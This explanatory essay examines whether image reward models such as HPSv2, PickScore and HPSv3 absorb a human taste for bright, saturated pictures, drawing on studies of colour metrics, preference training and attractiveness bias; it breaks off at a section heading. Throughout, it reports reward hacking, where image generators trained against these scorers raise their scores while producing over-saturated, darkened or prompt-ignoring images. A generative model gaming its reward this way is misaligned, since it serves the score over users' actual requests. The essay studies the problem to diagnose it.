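# Do image reward models inherit a human taste for bright, saturated pictures?

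## Brightness, saturation and the models that score images

An image reward model is a neural network that takes a picture, usually with its text prompt, and returns a number meant to predict how much people will like the picture. Researchers fit these networks to human ratings or choices, then use them to select training data for image generators, choose among finished images, and train the generators further. A known problem with further training is that the score can rise while the pictures get worse. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to score well on a reward model named HPSv2. The score kept rising, but the pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160. With a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the score also rose, but the pictures took on an unnaturally dark style.

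Engineers call this reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it in practical terms as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse. Colour is only one symptom. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, also found duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets under every reward they tried. Better generators still have the problem. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the newer FLUX.2-dev on preference scores alone, and the score kept rising after the quality had levelled off and begun to fall.

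### What the colour words mean

A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The colour terms in this debate, such as brightness and saturation, all refer to calculations on those three numbers.

Lightness, written L*, is how light a pixel looks, from 0 for black to 100 for white. It belongs to CIELAB, a colour space whose designers wanted equal steps in the numbers to look like roughly equal steps to the eye. The eye responds less than proportionally to added light, hence a cube root. For all but the darkest pixels,

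L* = 116 × (Y / Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16

where Y is the pixel's luminance (its light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength) and Yₙ is the luminance of white. A grey card that reflects 18 per cent of the light comes out at about 50. The average of L* over all the pixels gives a figure for the brightness of a whole image, and the standard deviation of L* is one common measure of its contrast, the spread between light and dark parts.

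CIELAB has two more axes, a* from green to red and b* from blue to yellow, with grey at zero on both. Chroma is the distance from that grey, C* = √(a*² + b*²). Saturation is chroma relative to lightness, so a brick in shadow can be as saturated as a brick in sunlight although its chroma is lower. Image software often uses a cheaper version from the colour model HSV (hue, saturation, value), where max and min are the largest and smallest of the pixel's three numbers:

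S = (max − min) / max

A terracotta pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 80 has an HSV saturation of (200 − 80) / 200 = 0.6. The table compares it with three others, with lightness and chroma calculated for an ordinary (sRGB) screen.

| Pixel (red, green, blue) | HSV saturation | Lightness L* | Chroma C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 120, 80 | 0.6 | 58 | 45 |
| 100, 60, 40 (every number halved) | 0.6 | 30 | 25 |
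| 200, 93, 40 (HSV saturation raised, same maximum) | 0.8 | 52 | 63 |
| 10, 0, 0 (looks black) | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |

Averaging HSV saturation over a dark picture can mislead because pixels that look black can count as fully saturated, as the last row shows. The more important problem is in the third row, where raising HSV saturation also darkened the pixel by six points of L*. An experimenter who makes that edit and sees a score change cannot yet tell whether the colour or the darkness caused it.

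Colourfulness describes a whole image. A common formula computes two signals for each pixel, rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B, and combines their standard deviations σ and means μ over the picture:

colourfulness = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3 × √(μ_rg² + μ_yb²)

A flat wall of the terracotta pixel's color scores 34, all of it from the second term. A market stall with many hues scores much higher because the first term increases with color variety.

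### How a scorer is made

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is the simplest scorer still in regular use. Its only input is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. The embedding comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The predictor's score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, used regression to fit the weights to people's ratings of how much they liked an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, so a dark picture gets the same score whether or not the user asked for a dark one.

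Schuhmann's team also tried larger networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. They kept the linear model because the images it ranked highest looked best to them. The scorer therefore reflects the team's taste as well as the raters'.

PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, all from 2023, rest on choices instead of ratings. A person compares images made for one prompt and prefers one to another. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, turns such choices into scores. It gives each image a strength r and sets the chance that image 1 beats image 2 at

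P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(winner beats loser) over the dataset. An image that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning, and one that scores 0.1 higher has a 52.5 per cent chance. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores.

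The three scorers are variations on this. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) created PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on 583,747 examples from users of a web app. The score is the match between the prompt's embedding and the image's, multiplied by a learned constant, and a tie counts as half a win for each image. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula and the same size of CLIP for HPSv2, with a dataset of 798,090 choices by paid labellers. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) built the scorer of the same name from BLIP, another image-and-text network. Trained annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and the researchers split these rankings into 136,892 pairs.

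On images like those they were trained on, these models predict people's preferences about as well as a person does. PickScore scored 70.5 per cent at predicting which image a user chose, compared with 68.0 per cent for human experts and 56.8 per cent for guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind. These scores include half credit when either the prediction or the user's choice was a tie, but not both. HPSv2 scored 83.3 per cent on its own test set, where two labellers agreed with each other 78.1 per cent of the time.

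Pairwise training creates two problems for colour. The first is that a label records which image won, but not why. If vivid images win 52.5 per cent of otherwise equal comparisons, the best-fitting scores will include a small but consistent gap of 0.1 in favour of vividness. The second is that the formula does not constrain the scores of images unlike any in the training pairs. Human liking may rise with saturation to a peak and then fall, but if few training images lie beyond the peak, the network has little data from which to learn the fall.

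### Which scorers are in use in 2026

Newer scorers mostly replace CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2-VL and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve instead of a single score, to allow for pairs on which annotators are unsure or mistaken. Its successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), moves to Qwen3-VL and adds 212,000 pairs with separate labels for following the prompt and for looking good, because older scorers were trained on images from dated generators such as SDXL and scored the output of current ones inaccurately. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model adapted to give scores directly, and a reasoning variant can compare two images and pick the better one.

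Some teams also question a general vision-language model about the picture. Ban and colleagues use one to answer yes-or-no checklists about whether the picture contains what the prompt requested, and combine the result with a preference-trained model's score. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports promising results from using vision-language models as rewards, and also tests training directly on people's judgements, without a scorer.

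The older scorers are still in use, though. Ban and colleagues train against both PickScore and their own scorer, which learned from about 5 million votes on Arena, a site where users compare generators blind. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) measures image quality with UnifiedReward, PickScore and the 2022 aesthetic predictor. Ma and colleagues also used that predictor to choose high-quality photographs for HPSv3's training data. They scored images from the internet with it and kept the top tenth of each category, 57,759 in all. Any colour leaning in the 2022 predictor therefore affected which photographs represent the upper end of quality for HPSv3, a 2025 scorer.

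While training the Arena scorer, Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images so that the scorer would depend less on such low-level statistics. At least one team building a current scorer therefore already treats colour as something that can bias the scores.

### What people do with a score

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion English-captioned images in the web-scraped LAION-5B collection and published subsets by minimum score: 600 million images at 5 or higher, 12 million at 6, and 625,000 at 6.5. Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on the subset at 5 and above, roughly a quarter of the images scored. A scorer's colour bias can therefore affect a generator through data filtering, before any preference training.

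In best-of-n selection, the generator makes n images and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, and human judges preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's plain output 71.4 per cent of the time. Selection can push colour only so far, because the chosen picture cannot be more saturated than the most saturated of the hundred.

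*Reinforcement learning.* GRPO, the method used in the FLUX.1-dev runs, repeatedly has the generator make a group of images for one prompt (eight in those runs), scores them, and adjusts the generator so that images like the above-average ones become more likely. The ceiling no longer applies, because each round starts from a generator that the previous round has already shifted, and the images can end up far from anything in the scorer's training data. A related method uses a fixed set of pairs. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made 16 candidates per prompt, paired the highest-scoring as winner with the lowest-scoring as loser, and trained the generator on those pairs.

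A scorer is a differentiable function, so its gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the score. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains the generator directly on this gradient. It runs the generator's 40-step denoising process to a randomly chosen point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and uses the gradient to update the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues also mix in the generator's original training objective to stop it from overfitting quickly. The gradient can point towards colours that no sample has yet shown, so this way of using a scorer would probably find its weak spots fastest. Hong and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suspected the same, but it remains a hypothesis.

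### What "inherit" would require

The statement that reward models inherit a human taste for bright, saturated pictures combines four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

Reward models can inherit a taste for bright, saturated pictures from people only if people have it. If they do, people shown two versions of a picture that differ only in colour should pick the brighter or more saturated one, at least up to some point. Psychophysics, the measurement of how people respond to controlled stimuli, can test this without involving image generators.

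For a reward model to inherit a human taste for bright, saturated pictures, the preference labels it learns from must reflect that taste. They may not, because the two images in a preference pair usually differ in much besides colour. Kirstain and colleagues found that images made at a guidance scale of 9 usually beat images made at 3. Guidance is a setting that pushes a generator to follow its prompt more closely, and they remark that high settings tend to give more vivid images, which people typically prefer. They may be right, but high guidance also changes how well the picture fits the prompt, and that could explain the result instead. Datasets also differ in how far looks alone predict people's choices. The LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, got 76.8 per cent of choices right on the HPSv2 test set but did no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic. Part of the reason is surely that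 the HPSv2 test set compares good generators with very poor ones, so looks alone often decide the choice.

Colour itself must also affect the scorer's output. A scorer could rate vivid pictures highly only because vivid pictures in its training data also tended to be sharp and well composed. A graded edit test can check this by changing the saturation or lightness of one image in measured steps, keeping everything else the same, and recording the score at each step.

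Finally, optimisation must expose the reward model's preference for bright, saturated images. A preference too weak to matter when ranking finished images may dominate after hundreds of training steps. If the first three claims hold and the generator still ends up making pictures more saturated than anyone likes, inheritance would explain why saturation rose but not why it rose so far.

### Biased by what standard?

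A camera that makes grass look greener than it was is biased relative to the real scene. Generated pictures have no real scene to be compared with, so the nearest substitute is naturalness, or how closely a picture matches what an observer expects such a scene to look like.

An attractive image can still fail to match the user's prompt. Someone who asks for a foggy harbour at dawn and gets a blazing sunrise has reason to complain, even if the sunrise is beautiful. A model can also depart from the style the user requested. Given a prompt for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX.2-dev kept to the style, but the version that Ban and colleagues trained drifted towards photorealism.

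Another standard is considered human judgement, meaning what people would say about a picture after looking at it for as long as they liked, perhaps after seeing fifty others with the same glow. This may differ from their quick choice between two images. The usual definition of reward hacking relies on considered judgement, since it uses people's verdict on the images to challenge the score.

The same picture can meet one standard and fail another. A travel poster that shows a bay in impossible turquoise misrepresents the scene but follows the prompt, and people may still like it however long they consider it. So an experiment showing that people like colours more vivid than life would be enough to show that a scorer is biased by the first standard, but not by the other two.

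### Three views of the drift

The inheritance view holds that people like bright, saturated pictures and rate them higher, and that reward models learn this preference from the ratings. A second view holds that each reward model has its own colour preferences. It builds on Shen and colleagues' finding that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid images and PickScore gives them lower scores, although both models learned from human choices. The optimiser view, which Wang and colleagues defend, puts much of the blame on a training procedure that exaggerates trivial differences in score until the generator produces extreme images.

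These views can overlap. An optimiser can push a quality that people like past the point where they like it, and the first and third views would then both be right about the same garish picture. The drift towards darker images under UnifiedReward is harder to attribute to a human taste for brightness, and anyone who explains the models' preferences by inheritance alone has to account for it.

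## The view that reward models inherit human taste

A preference label does not record why an image won, so a scorer learns from choices based on looks as well as those based on fit to the prompt. Looks alone predict a good share of choices. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that uses the image but not the prompt, and it picked the winner in 65.0 per cent of Pick-a-Pic pairs. CLIP, which uses the prompt but has no preference training, got 64.3 per cent, and PickScore got 74.8 per cent. Nobody knows whether the image-only scorer relies on colour, defects such as mangled hands, or other qualities.

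How much a reward model favors looks probably depends on what its raters were asked to judge. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that a CLIP-based scorer tracks aesthetic appeal far more than fidelity to the prompt, and attributes this to open-ended questions to annotators and CLIP's weak grasp of complex prompts. Arena's own scorer has the same problem, even though it was trained on five million votes. Ban and colleagues write that preference votes largely fail to reflect whether a picture contains every object the prompt asked for.

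*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast and saturation among the superficial features that a generator may exploit when a scorer reduces every kind of preference to one number. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the image-model company Krea, which found the LAION predictor "highly biased" towards bright images. These remarks are about what scorers reward and don't show that the bias came from people.

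### How a slight preference can lose its limit

Suppose one image is 10 per cent more saturated than another but otherwise identical, and people choose it 55 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two images' scores equals the log-odds of the choice, which here is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. A reward model that fits these choices well will therefore score the more saturated image about 0.20 higher.

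An image with 100 per cent more saturation is far outside anything in the scorer's training pairs. If the scorer extends the pattern linearly, the gap is ten times as large, about 2.0, and the predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−2.0), or 88 per cent.

Real preference may already have turned down by then, since human liking for saturation tends to follow an inverted U. For comparison, take an imaginary public whose liking peaks at 30 per cent extra saturation. With x as the extra saturation in per cent, let its preference be

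r(x) = 0.0004 × (60x − x²)

which also gives 0.20 at x = 10. The two versions then separate quickly.

| Extra saturation | Win rate, straight line | Win rate, curve that peaks at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 55 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 65 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 77 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 88 per cent | 17 per cent |

When saturation is doubled, the reward model predicts a nearly 90% chance that the oversaturated picture will be preferred, but this group of people would reject it five times out of six.

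The scorer needs examples from beyond the peak, because more labels of the kind it already has would hardly help. At a 5 per cent difference, the line predicts a 52.5 per cent win rate and the curve 52.8. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 160,000 comparisons at exactly that difference, which is more than all the pairs in ImageReward's training set.

In this way, a scorer can turn people's small but real preference for more colour into an unbounded one. Its score keeps rising as colour is added, so the only limit is what a screen can display. The random colour changes that Ban and colleagues make during training should reduce this effect without removing it. If each image in a pair gets its own random change, and the changes vary as much as the original colour differences did, the learned slope falls to roughly half. The scorer would still predict a win rate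 of about 73 per cent at double saturation.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that scores change linearly with saturation. Real scorers are deep networks, and even the LAION predictor, a weighted sum, is linear only in CLIP's embedding, which need not change steadily as saturation rises. A scorer's output could level off early or fall for reasons unrelated to human taste. The calculation therefore shows that ordinary preference labels are compatible with a scorer that keeps rewarding more saturation, but graded edit tests are needed to establish whether any actual scorer does so.

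### The closest demonstrated case: attractive faces

The fullest attempt to trace a taste from people to reward models concerns faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first had 47 participants rank 20 sets of four faces. All the faces were described as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked them by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. All the participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

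The key comparison is between the two real photographs in each set, because neither should contain generation errors. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

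Those p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect. A simulated leaderboard gives some idea of it. In each set, the researchers paired an attractive generated face with a less attractive real one (average ratings 67.9 and 34.1) and replayed the participants' choices between them. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three under Elo's formula. When the real faces were more attractive, by a much smaller margin of 9.8 rating points, they led by 12 Elo points.

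The researchers then tested seven scorers. They used a neural network to edit 100 face photographs along 40 labelled attributes, such as "pale skin", "chubby" and "attractive", changing one attribute at a time at four random strengths to make 16,000 images. The scorers rated the images with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers correlated each scorer's ratings with the strength of each edit. HPSv2.1 is an update of HPSv2, and MPS is another scorer trained on human preferences.

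| Scorer | Learned from preference comparisons | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 0.68 | attractive |
| PickScore | yes | 0.64 | attractive |
| HPSv3 | yes | 0.52 | attractive |
| MPS | yes | 0.49 | attractive |
| ImageReward | yes | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | no | outside its top five (at most 0.31) | blond hair (0.37) |
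| CLIP | no | outside its top five (at most 0.27) | heavy make-up (−0.33) |

The last two rows are the controls, and CLIP is the better one. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so any leaning they have that CLIP lacks very probably came from preference training. LAION-Aesthetics is an awkward control because it was also trained on human ratings, though of one image at a time. If models simply inherit the taste of their raters, it should favour attractive faces too. Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in its strongest attributes, but these include blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and no moustache, which would fit an earlier audit they cite that found the predictor scores images of women above images of men. They also cite work that found race and gender biases in preference models, so scorers encode more than quality and attractiveness.

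An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also smooth its skin or change its colouring. The researchers therefore used unedited photographs and HPSv3, the only one of the preference scorers whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two photo collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. In a regression that drops weak predictors first, attractiveness stayed in far longer than any other facial attribute.

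On generated faces scored with the prompts that produced them, the correlations for the four most affected scorers ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the scorer and the generator. Adjusting each score in proportion to the face's predicted attractiveness brought most of these correlations close to zero.

Even a moderate correlation can have a large effect once someone optimises for the score. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise for 20 steps to raise the images' HPSv2.1 score for that prompt. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.15 to 0.87, even though the prompt specified an unattractive face.

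### Why ImageReward might lean less

ImageReward was also trained on human judgments, yet its preference for attractive faces is about half as strong as PickScore's. The annotators' instructions may explain the difference. Pick-a-Pic's instructions were to click the image the user personally preferred. ImageReward's annotators ranked images by their match to the text, their fidelity and their harmlessness, and before ranking they had to describe each image and rate its quality. That may have slowed them down and kept them focused on the task. The difference between the two instructions in the user study also supports this explanation.

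The role of the labeling instructions remains a guess, because ImageReward differs from PickScore in other ways, such as using BLIP instead of CLIP. ImageReward's leaning disappeared with detailed captions written by a language model, whereas the other preference scorers kept some of theirs, so it may rely more on the text than they do. To settle this, someone would have to train the same network twice on the same image pairs, once with labels collected under each instruction.

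### What a colour version would need

This evidence is only about faces. People may respond to attractive faces in ways they don't respond to a saturated meadow, and a scorer could pick up one taste without the other. For the colour question, the face study shows that a human taste can reach a scorer. A preference unrelated to the prompt can show up in people's rankings even when they are supposed to judge fidelity, and a similar preference appears in scorers trained on comparisons but not in the network they started from.

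A colour version would begin with the same step, asking people to rank photographs that differ only in saturation or lightness, under both a fidelity and an aesthetic instruction. The scorers would then rate the same photographs, as would their underlying networks before any preference training. If CLIP already scores vivid pictures higher, PickScore's preference for them may come from CLIP's training on web images and captions rather than from the human raters. The edits would also have to go well past the point where people stop liking them, because up to that point a scorer that has learned where human preference peaks gives nearly the same results as one that hasn't.

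Colour is easier to manipulate precisely than facial attractiveness. Arithmetic on pixel values can raise saturation by exactly 20 per cent while holding lightness steady, whereas making a face 20 per cent more attractive takes a neural network, and researchers have to trust that it made the intended change.

### When the user asks for a dull picture

A taste unrelated to the prompt should be easiest to see when the prompt asks for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues use this idea in a position paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), which first appeared as *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025). They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that people usually mark down, such as flat light, muddy colour, blur or a gloomy mood. They took these qualities from the labelling guidelines for another scorer, VisionReward,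 whose annotators grade colour brightness among other things, so that scorer takes brightness into account by design.

Each pair had one image made from the plain caption and one from the rewritten caption. The scorers rated both images against the rewritten caption, and the correct choice was the image that followed it. A large vision-language model determined which image that was, and it agreed with human judges 92 per cent of the time, excluding ties. BLIP chose correctly in 96.5 per cent of pairs and CLIP in 91.3. The scorers trained on preferences all did worse: PickScore got 85.1 per cent, ImageReward 76.2, MPS 70.6, HPSv2.1 56.5 and HPSv3 38.1, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

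BLIP and CLIP could follow these prompts, so the prompts were not too hard. Preference training seems to have made the other scorers override them. But a simple account of inheritance has trouble explaining why those scorers differ so much. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are both based on CLIP and were both trained on human preferences, yet they ended up almost 29 points apart.

A smaller test changed only the expression on a face. HPSv3 scored the happy version 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the frightened one 10.6. Guo and colleagues report that it chose the happy face 81 per cent of the time when the prompt specified anger.

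Their main results combine colour with blur, bad framing and distortion, but the published data, *aas benchmark 2*, include individual scores. Four of the first sixteen examples list colour brightness among the qualities to spoil. Each cell in the table gives the score of the image that followed the request, then the score of the clean image that ignored it.

| Request | HPSv3 | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
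|---|---|---|---|
| Motorbike in a dim, muted scene | 9.08 / 11.04 | 0.243 / 0.290 | 1.42 / 0.56 |
| Fire hydrant on a dark, broken pavement | 7.68 / 13.62 | 0.252 / 0.300 | −1.47 / 0.62 |
| Snowboarder, overly dark, with muddy colours | 8.04 / 12.14 | 0.248 / 0.277 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| Woman on the phone, clashing and overexposed colours | 14.51 / 15.47 | 0.337 / 0.293 | 0.71 / 0.29 |

HPSv3 scored the clean image higher in all four cases, HPSv2 in three and ImageReward in one. Four examples are weak evidence, and the prompts also included things like warped limbs and awkward framing. Still, ImageReward's scores again went against the prompt least often.

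The motorbike example shows how the prompt and the preference for clean pictures both affect the score. With the plain caption, HPSv3 gave the dark picture 0.73 and the clean one 15.64. When the caption asked for darkness, the dark picture gained more than eight points and the clean one lost more than four. The request clearly affected the scores, but the clean picture still scored higher after a swing of almost 13 points.

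One of the paper's own examples suggests that HPSv3 does not reward brightness and colour as such. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* is full of bright, unnatural colour, but HPSv3 gave it 1.73, even with a prompt that explicitly asked for Fauvism, the movement the painting helped to start. Typical attractive generated images get around 15. The low score is consistent with a preference for polished, conventional pictures, which may often be bright and colourful, but not with a simple preference for saturation.

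Generators trained on these scores drift towards strong colour, at least in the examples the researchers chose. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX trained mainly on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. When asked for dim, flat or muddy scenes, it produced pictures that the researchers call "hyper-saturated". In about 64 per cent of cases, the picture it made from a rewritten caption matched that caption no better than the picture it made from the plain caption did.

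### Is a widely shared taste a bias?

One could reply that if most people prefer bright pictures to murky ones, a reward model that scores bright pictures higher is working correctly, and a generator that pleases most users by default is a sensible product. On this view, many of the requests in the test were for technical flaws such as blur, and it is no loss if a model tends not to produce them.

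Guo and colleagues respond to this reply by arguing that clarity is the only quality they tested that could count as technical, and that even blur can suggest motion or mood. They treat darkness, muted colour and sadness as artistic choices. They consider it unfair to sacrifice users with unusual needs to the majority. They also consider it bad business, because people use these tools for control, and they think an image editor that wouldn't blur pictures would seem absurd. They see little trade-off, since Google's Nano Banana makes both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well. They want instructions to take priority over general taste, which they call a weak proxy for the wishes of a user who has asked for discomfort or decay.

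The reply is strong when the prompt doesn't specify colour. A picture of a beach must have some level of vividness, and the majority's taste is a better guess than most. But if the prompt asks for a dim room, the reply fails by its own standard, because the scorer should predict the preference of the person who wrote the prompt, and that person has just stated it.

Mannering and colleagues set a stricter standard for faces. They want attractiveness to affect a score only when the prompt specifies it, even if most people would prefer the prettier face, partly because seeing idealised faces all the time may harm people's view of their own bodies. A slightly too blue sea seems unlikely to do similar harm, and a scorer that ignored saturation would probably predict people's choices less well. For colour, the more modest standard seems right: scores should follow common taste unless the prompt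 specifies otherwise.

The defence from shared taste applies only as far as the scorer's preferences match people's. In the saturation example, the scorer's predictions match the public's choices at 10 per cent, but it later gives an 88 per cent chance of winning to a picture that the same public would choose only 17 per cent of the time. "People like it" is false of that picture, even though the scorer learned about saturation entirely from what people liked.

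## The view that each reward model has its own colour leanings

The main evidence that reward models have different colour leanings comes from one experiment, in which Shen and colleagues trained the same generators on different scorers. They got bright, vivid, detailed pictures with HPSv2 but dim, muted, simple ones with PickScore. If every reward model had learned the same human taste for bright, saturated pictures, both should have shifted the colours in the same direction. UnifiedReward's drift to dark images is also hard to reconcile with a shared taste.

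### The inpainting experiment

The task was inpainting, in which a generator fills a masked part of a picture to fit a prompt. The researchers used two base models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, which differ in architecture and training method. They built training pairs from the best and worst of 16 candidates, as described earlier, for each of nine scorers. Six were the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward. The other three, CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder, mainly measure how well a picture matches its text.

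Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only the pairs. For an image generator, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(−β × [(E_w − E_w⁰) − (E_l − E_l⁰)])

E_w and E_l are the generator's errors when it removes added noise from the winner and the loser. The superscript zero marks the original generator's errors, σ is the logistic function, and a larger β keeps the generator closer to the original. The loss falls as the generator gets better at denoising winners relative to losers. If a scorer's winners tend to be more vivid, the generator learns vividness regardless of why they won.

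GPT-4 then scored the results out of 100, with 40 points for looks, 30 for structure and 30 for fit to the prompt. On 500 pairs of results, it agreed with human volunteers 86 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for HPSv2 and 80 per cent for PickScore. BrushBench and EditBench are sets of test pictures.

| Who chose the training pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
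|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| All nine (ensemble) | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

Training on PickScore's pairs helped BrushNet much more than training on HPSv2's did, while HPSv2's were slightly better for FLUX.1 Fill. Shen and colleagues say this is because BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, so HPSv2 makes them garish, whereas FLUX.1 Fill's are plain and benefit from stronger colour. The explanation is well supported for BrushNet. The evidence is weaker for FLUX.1 Fill, where the BrushBench gap is only half a point and training on random pairs changed the score by 0.4.

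The two scorers' results also conflict on BrushNet, where training on PickScore's pairs lowered the average HPSv2 score on BrushBench from 27.51 to 27.32. This conflict did not appear on FLUX.1 Fill, where training on HPSv2's pairs raised the average PickScore from 22.33 to 22.36, slightly more than training on PickScore's own pairs did (22.34). How far the two scorers disagree therefore depends on the generator.

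None of these numbers measures colour. The 2025 paper's claim that one scorer leads to vivid pictures and the other to muted ones is based on looking at samples.

### What the follow-up measured

Shen and colleagues added colour ratings in a June 2026 follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++*. GPT-4 and Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, each rated the trained generators' BrushBench pictures for brightness and colour.

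| Generator and scorer | Brightness, GPT-4 | Colour, GPT-4 | Brightness, Qwen3-VL | Colour, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, HPSv2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| BrushNet, ensemble | 78.2 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| BrushNet, PickScore | 73.5 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, ensemble | 76.4 | 70.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, PickScore | 76.1 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 81.4 |

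HPSv2 comes out above PickScore on colour in every comparison, but the evidence for a difference comes mostly from BrushNet. The gap there is 10.6 points according to GPT-4 and 3.0 according to Qwen3-VL. On FLUX.1 Fill, it is 1.2 points according to GPT-4 and 0.3 according to Qwen3-VL.

The table has no row for the untrained generators, so it doesn't show whether each reward model raised or lowered the colour rating. If BrushNet's rating before training was 76, HPSv2 raised it and PickScore lowered it. If it was 65, both raised it, but by different amounts. The researchers describe BrushNet as vibrant, which makes the first case more likely. The ratings are also ambiguous, since a high mark for colour could mean vivid colour or well-chosen colour. Average lightness and chroma would have been easy to calculate and much clearer.

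Training settings may also explain some of the gap. The main comparison used the same settings for every scorer, but the researchers tuned the settings separately for each scorer in later experiments. They gave HPSv2 a learning rate 100 times PickScore's on BrushNet and 10 times on FLUX.1 Fill. They don't say which runs produced the pictures they rated for colour. If the tuned runs did, HPSv2's pictures may be more vivid partly because training changed the generator more. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that HPSv2's scores barely change with skin lightness, which is another reason not to assume that it strongly rewards brightness itself.

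### Averaging the scorers

The ensemble ranks the 16 candidates under each of the nine scorers, averages the ranks, and takes the best and worst. If HPSv2 ranks a vivid picture second and PickScore ranks it fourteenth, its average rank across those two is eighth, so colour alone is unlikely to make it the winner or the loser. The ensemble came close to the better single scorer on both generators, and its colour ratings fell between those of the two scorers, as expected if each scorer made different errors and averaging cancelled them.

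Some errors don't cancel, though, and in the follow-up Shen and colleagues conclude that the ensemble still suffers from reward hacking. They also tried a calibrated version, which trains the generator to match the share of rival candidates that each picture beats. This improved GPT-4's marks, but they found that it amplified biases the scorers have in common. To offset this, they gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, neither of which was trained on preferences. The need for that correction suggests that the preference-trained scorers share a bias, as the inheritance view would predict.

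The first paper contained a hint of this. Six public scorers, including HPSv2, were used to compare the trained versions of FLUX.1 Fill on both benchmarks, and the version trained with HPSv2 came first or second in 9 of 12 comparisons. For BrushNet, HPSv3 gave the HPSv2 version 5.98 on BrushBench and gave both the PickScore version and the untrained model 5.75. PickScore may be an exception among reward models that otherwise lean the same way.

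### Red, purple and overexposed

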